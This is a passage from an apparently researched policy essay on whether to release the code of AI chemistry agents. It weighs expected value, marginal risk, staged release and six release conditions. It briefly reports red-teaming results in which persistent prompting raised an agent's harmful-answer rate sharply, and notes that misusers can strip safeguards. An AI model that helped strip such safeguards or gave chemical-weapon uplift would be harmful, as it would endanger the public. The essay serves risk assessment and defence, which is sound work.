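| Decision | Evidence shows a net loss (10%) | Evidence is reassuring (90%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | −$15 million | $5 million | $3.0 million |
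| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | $4 million | $3.6 million |

The agent would pass the basic test because releasing it now has a positive expected value, but waiting has a higher expected value. With these costs, waiting is worthwhile whenever q is above 6.25%.

The calculation assumes that the evidence will arrive. If the necessary study has only an even chance of being done, and the developer will release the agent after a year without it, waiting saves an expected $750,000 and still costs $900,000. A team that decides to wait should therefore arrange the study itself or know who is doing it. The condition that Boiko and colleagues set in *Nature* did not meet this standard, because the team could have learned from new US regulations what the law required, but not whether its agent was dangerous.

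### Uncertain inputs and missing costs

The two chances of misuse are the hardest inputs to estimate. Serious chemical attacks are too rare for anyone to measure a change of half a percentage point, and uplift studies have scored written plans rather than actual attacks.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) addresses the same difficulty for open-weight models with a six-step framework, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. An assessor specifies the threat, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, presents evidence of marginal risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The first paper applies the framework to earlier studies of misuse and finds many of them incomplete. Those studies could not by themselves show that open models had increased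 the risk, but a lack of evidence doesn't show that there was no increase.

The best policy can also change with the inputs. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled four ways to release a powerful AI model, ranging from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions, using 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Controlled access was the best policy in 18.3% of the combinations. It was best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter of combinations with the least casual misuse, and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Commey chose the input ranges for illustration, so these shares are not probabilities. Several of the inputs that matter most, such as how long a capable adversary needs to find a substitute, are still unmeasured.

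Commey also separates the groups that a restriction delays, which the simple formula combines. Restriction delays only people who lack another route to a similar capability. A skilled programmer can build a substitute for an ordinary chemistry agent, so restricting one mainly delays people who can't program, whether they are honest or not.

The argument that openness helps defenders is weaker in chemistry than in cybersecurity. Delaying honest users' access to a cybersecurity model can be dangerous, because they could have used it to repair software before someone attacked it. But a chemist who uses an agent to find a better catalyst does not protect anyone from a chemical attack. The case for releasing a chemistry agent therefore has to rest mostly on its benefits to science.

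The formula also does not account for who bears the harm. Commey describes a private developer as weighing its profit against only the share of the harm it would bear. In the invented example, a developer who received the whole $5 million benefit but bore 1% of the harm would accept an increase in risk of up to 50 percentage points, a hundred times the limit for society as a whole. The people an attack would injure have no part in the decision and may receive none of the benefit. The opposite bias is also possible, because a company that sells access to a hosted agent profits from keeping the code private and does not bear the loss when other scientists are unable to do their research.

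Small risks can also add up over successive releases, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. Ten agents that each added 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a billion-dollar disaster would individually pass the invented test, but together they would add about 4 points. If each release brought $5 million of benefits, the total of $50 million would still exceed the expected harm of about $40 million, but the public might reasonably reject the releases.

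### The Coscientist team's recommendations

Since a developer cannot measure these inputs accurately, it also needs conditions that it can check. The Coscientist team made an early attempt in its April 2023 preprint. Boiko and colleagues wrote that, at the very least, developers of such systems should follow four recommendations:

- A person should review and approve potentially sensitive experiments, and specialists should oversee what the agent does in the physical world.
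- A machine-learning model should screen compounds for potentially harmful structures, because the agent is worse at recognising new dangers than known ones.
- Developers should keep the agent's sources of information accurate and up to date.
- Encryption and access control should protect the system from intruders and tampering.

These are sensible rules for running an agent, but they do not settle whether to release its code. Anyone with a private copy can skip the human review and turn off the screening. Good information mainly prevents accidents, but it could also make a misuser's plans more reliable.

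The recommendation to screen new compounds creates a further problem, because a model that recognises harmful structures can also be used to find them, as the MegaSyn experiment showed. A well-trained screening model may therefore be the part of an agent that the developer most needs to keep on its own server.

### Six conditions for release

The conditions below combine the useful parts of the two teams' positions with later proposals for AI models and scientific agents.

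#### Judge each component separately

Bran and colleagues treated risky new tools as a reason to strengthen safeguards. A developer can apply the same reasoning to every part of an agent, including its prompts, data and run logs. For each part, the developer should ask whether it is already public, whether it contains data or training that others would struggle to reproduce, and whether it can act in the physical world.

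The ChemCrow paper describes its tools one by one, so a reviewer could assess each one quite easily. The tools that calculate a molecule's weight and check whether it is already patented need little attention, but those that propose modified molecules, plan syntheses and send instructions to a robot deserve a closer look.

Judging each part of an agent separately lets a developer publish most of it even if one part is too risky. It also prevents the developer from withholding harmless code because of a vague concern about the whole project.

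#### Test the complete agent against its base model

Parts that are harmless separately can be riskier together, so the developer must also test the whole agent. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping the base model as a reference. Without it, a developer can't tell whether the harness caused a weakness or the model already had it.

The test should include persistent attempts to get a harmful answer. The ChemToolAgent harness made little difference to how GPT-5.5 answered plainly worded requests, but it raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 60% in Lee and colleagues' most persistent test. A developer who tried only plainly worded requests would have missed most of this increase.

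The developer should test both whether the agent refuses dangerous requests and how much ability its code adds. It can measure the added ability by comparing the agent with the same model using public tools in a simple loop. Chemists should check whether the answers would work. The developer should publish the scores but not the harmful answers.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommends that developers assess how people could modify a model for misuse before releasing it. For a chemistry agent, this would mean assessing it with the built-in checks removed and the strongest available open-weight model connected, because a misuser could make both changes.

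Even if an agent gave no harmful answers to 50 randomly chosen requests, its true rate of harmful answers could be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

#### Retest when the model or the tools change

The ChemCrow trigger for repeating safety tests covers only new tools. Lee and colleagues would also repeat them when the base model, the instructions or the software that coordinates the tools changes.

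Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, make a similar recommendation for open-weight models. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would require new tests after material changes to a model's training, its ability to use tools or how its developer releases it.

Retesting cannot make copies that are already public safer. If a new base model makes an old harness dangerous, the developer can only warn users, report the problem to the company that hosts the model and withhold the next version. The developer should therefore leave a safety margin when it first decides whether to release the code. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones for much the same reason.

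#### Keep purchasing and laboratory work behind outside controls

Later work supports the Coscientist team's emphasis on overseeing an agent's physical actions. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for automated research, concludes that dual-use risk is concentrated where capable agents are connected to cloud laboratories and to laboratories in which software chooses the experiments.

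*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes a system in which the laboratory's own services control the instruments. This division of authority is a better model than ChemCrow's request for the user's permission, which is not enough.

Checks on purchases alone are not enough. The OPCW working group notes that someone who combines a synthesis planner with a remote laboratory might never handle the precursors or operate the equipment. Authorities that monitor sales of chemicals and equipment would then have incomplete information, since a supplier might receive an order from a reputable laboratory without knowing who requested the work. The group therefore expects controls in the laboratory's software to become more important, including identity checks, activity logs and rules about which jobs users may submit. It cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations operating cloud laboratories.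 If the number is still that small, common rules should be feasible.

A public release should not include working supplier accounts or laboratory credentials. If the code can place orders or start experiments, the supplier or laboratory should have to approve each action through a system that the user cannot edit.

#### Get independent review

Developers have a stake in the decision and often lack the expertise to make it. Carter and Butchello write that a good assessment requires knowledge of how people develop weapons, where they tend to fail and what other resources they could use. They think developers should ideally work with biosecurity experts, but recognise that many cannot get this help. A chemistry team would need a specialist in chemical weapons and at least one reviewer who gains nothing from publication or secrecy.

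The amount of review should depend on the agent. Tse and colleagues reserve outside audits and the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and accept simpler evaluation for models well below that level. Similarly, two outside colleagues could review a harness that only connects public tools. An agent with a new toxicity model would need specialists who can examine the unpublished test results.

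Small teams may have trouble finding suitable reviewers. The OPCW working group recommends that the organisation keep a list of companies that offer AI synthesis planning and discuss the risks with them. If the OPCW extended this contact to universities, it could help developers find reviewers without having to approve releases itself.

#### Name a date or event for reconsideration

The Coscientist and ChemCrow teams both set conditions that depended on later events. Neither team named a date, so nothing required them to revisit the decision.

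Commey suggests that developers write a release memorandum stating what would lead them to reopen the decision. Possible triggers include a competing model, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and a promised protection that never appears. A chemistry team could add a yearly review that takes place even if none of these things happens.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers release a model in stages, starting with hosted or restricted access and publishing the weights only if no substantial harm appears over a sufficient period. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3. Citing dual-use risks, it let selected security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

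A period without reported harm is weak evidence about rare disasters. An agent that added 0.6 percentage points of risk over ten years would fail the invented test, yet it would have a better than 99% chance of causing no disaster in that time. A hosted trial is more useful for finding common problems, such as dangerous mistakes and failed refusals. The developer should decide in advance which of these problems would stop the release.

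### Three hypothetical agents

The table applies the conditions to three invented agents. Each uses a hosted base model, but its users could switch to an open-weight one.

| Question | Literature searcher | Synthesis planner | Agent that orders materials and runs robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it add? | A convenient way to search published papers | A reaction model trained on unpublished results | Automatic purchasing and experiments |
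| What should the developer test? | Refusals, with and without the harness | Refusals, and plans compared with those from public tools | Everything required for the planner, and whether the agent can exceed the laboratory's limits |
| Who should review it? | Two colleagues outside the team | Chemists and a chemical weapons specialist | The same people and laboratory safety staff |
| What should the developer release? | All the code, if refusals hold up | The harness, with the reaction model hosted at first | Planning code and a simulator, with real equipment only through a supervised laboratory |
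| When should it reconsider? | When it changes the base model or search tools | When the expert comparison is finished | When laboratories adopt reliable checks on submitted jobs |

#### The literature searcher

The literature searcher finds published papers, summarises them and links each statement to its source. It has no restricted documents and cannot run experiments. Anyone can already do the same work with a library and a general-purpose model, so releasing it should increase risk very little.

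The developer still needs to test refusals. If the harness weakens them, the developer should try different instructions before publishing. Waiting a year would make little sense, since a team could complete the test in much less time.

#### The synthesis planner

The component review separates the synthesis planner's public planning tools from the team's own model for predicting reactions. Other researchers could quickly rebuild the harness, so the team can publish it once the refusal tests are satisfactory. They could not rebuild the reaction model as quickly, because only the team has the results used to train it.

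Chemists should compare the reaction model's plans with those from public planners, including for a restricted set of hazardous compounds. Ideally, the developer would also arrange a controlled study with people who have laboratory training, since there is least evidence about this group. The developer can release the model if it offers no meaningful advantage on hazardous compounds. Otherwise, the developer should keep it hosted or share it through managed access.

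The case for waiting is clearest here because a specific study could change the decision, and delay would do little harm while honest chemists could use the hosted version.

#### The agent that orders materials and runs robots

The third agent chooses a route, buys what it needs, runs the experiment and tries again if the reaction fails. Publishing its code for moving liquid between wells would add little, because the liquid handler the Coscientist team used has a publicly documented programming interface. The sensitive code is the software that connects planning, purchasing and repeated experiments without a chemist in between. A lack of practical skill currently stops beginners, and this software could make up for some of it.

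On present evidence, the developer should not publish this part, because a user with a private robot would face no laboratory checks. The team could run the agent in a supervised laboratory and give the code to institutions that control their own equipment.

The developer could also publish a simulator that returns recorded results from harmless experiments. Other researchers could then check how the agent makes decisions, though not whether it works with real equipment.

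### Remaining disagreements

Advocates of release and advocates of withholding could accept all six conditions and still disagree about these agents. They could disagree even about the literature searcher if its harness weakened the model's refusals. An advocate of release might publish it anyway because anyone can read the papers its answers come from, while an advocate of withholding might object that a direct answer saves a misuser the work of finding and understanding those papers.

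They would disagree more about the planner's reaction model. Even if expert tests found it slightly better than public planners for hazardous compounds, no test could show exactly how much that advantage would change the chance of an attack.

An advocate of withholding might also set H at $100 billion, to include the worst plausible attack and the public backlash against scientific AI that Gomes feared. With B still at $5 million, the largest acceptable increase in risk would fall to 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000, and no study could show that the actual increase was smaller than that.

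The outcome would then depend on who has the burden of proof. CFG's rule would keep the reaction model closed, while a presumption of openness, like the one in the *Science* article on biological data, would let the developer release it.

The two sides also interpret p₀ differently. An advocate of release may expect another team to publish a similar model within months, so withholding this one would prevent very little. An advocate of withholding may reply that teams watch what their colleagues do, so one refusal can make others more likely. This is partly a factual question, which researchers could investigate by asking later developers whether the Coscientist team's decision influenced theirs.

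Both sides might agree to keep the third agent in a supervised laboratory for now, but they would disagree about what should prompt them to reconsider. An advocate of release might be satisfied once the major cloud laboratories screen every job. An advocate of withholding would point out that such screening doesn't cover privately owned robots, and might wait until the robots' manufacturers or owners had comparable controls.
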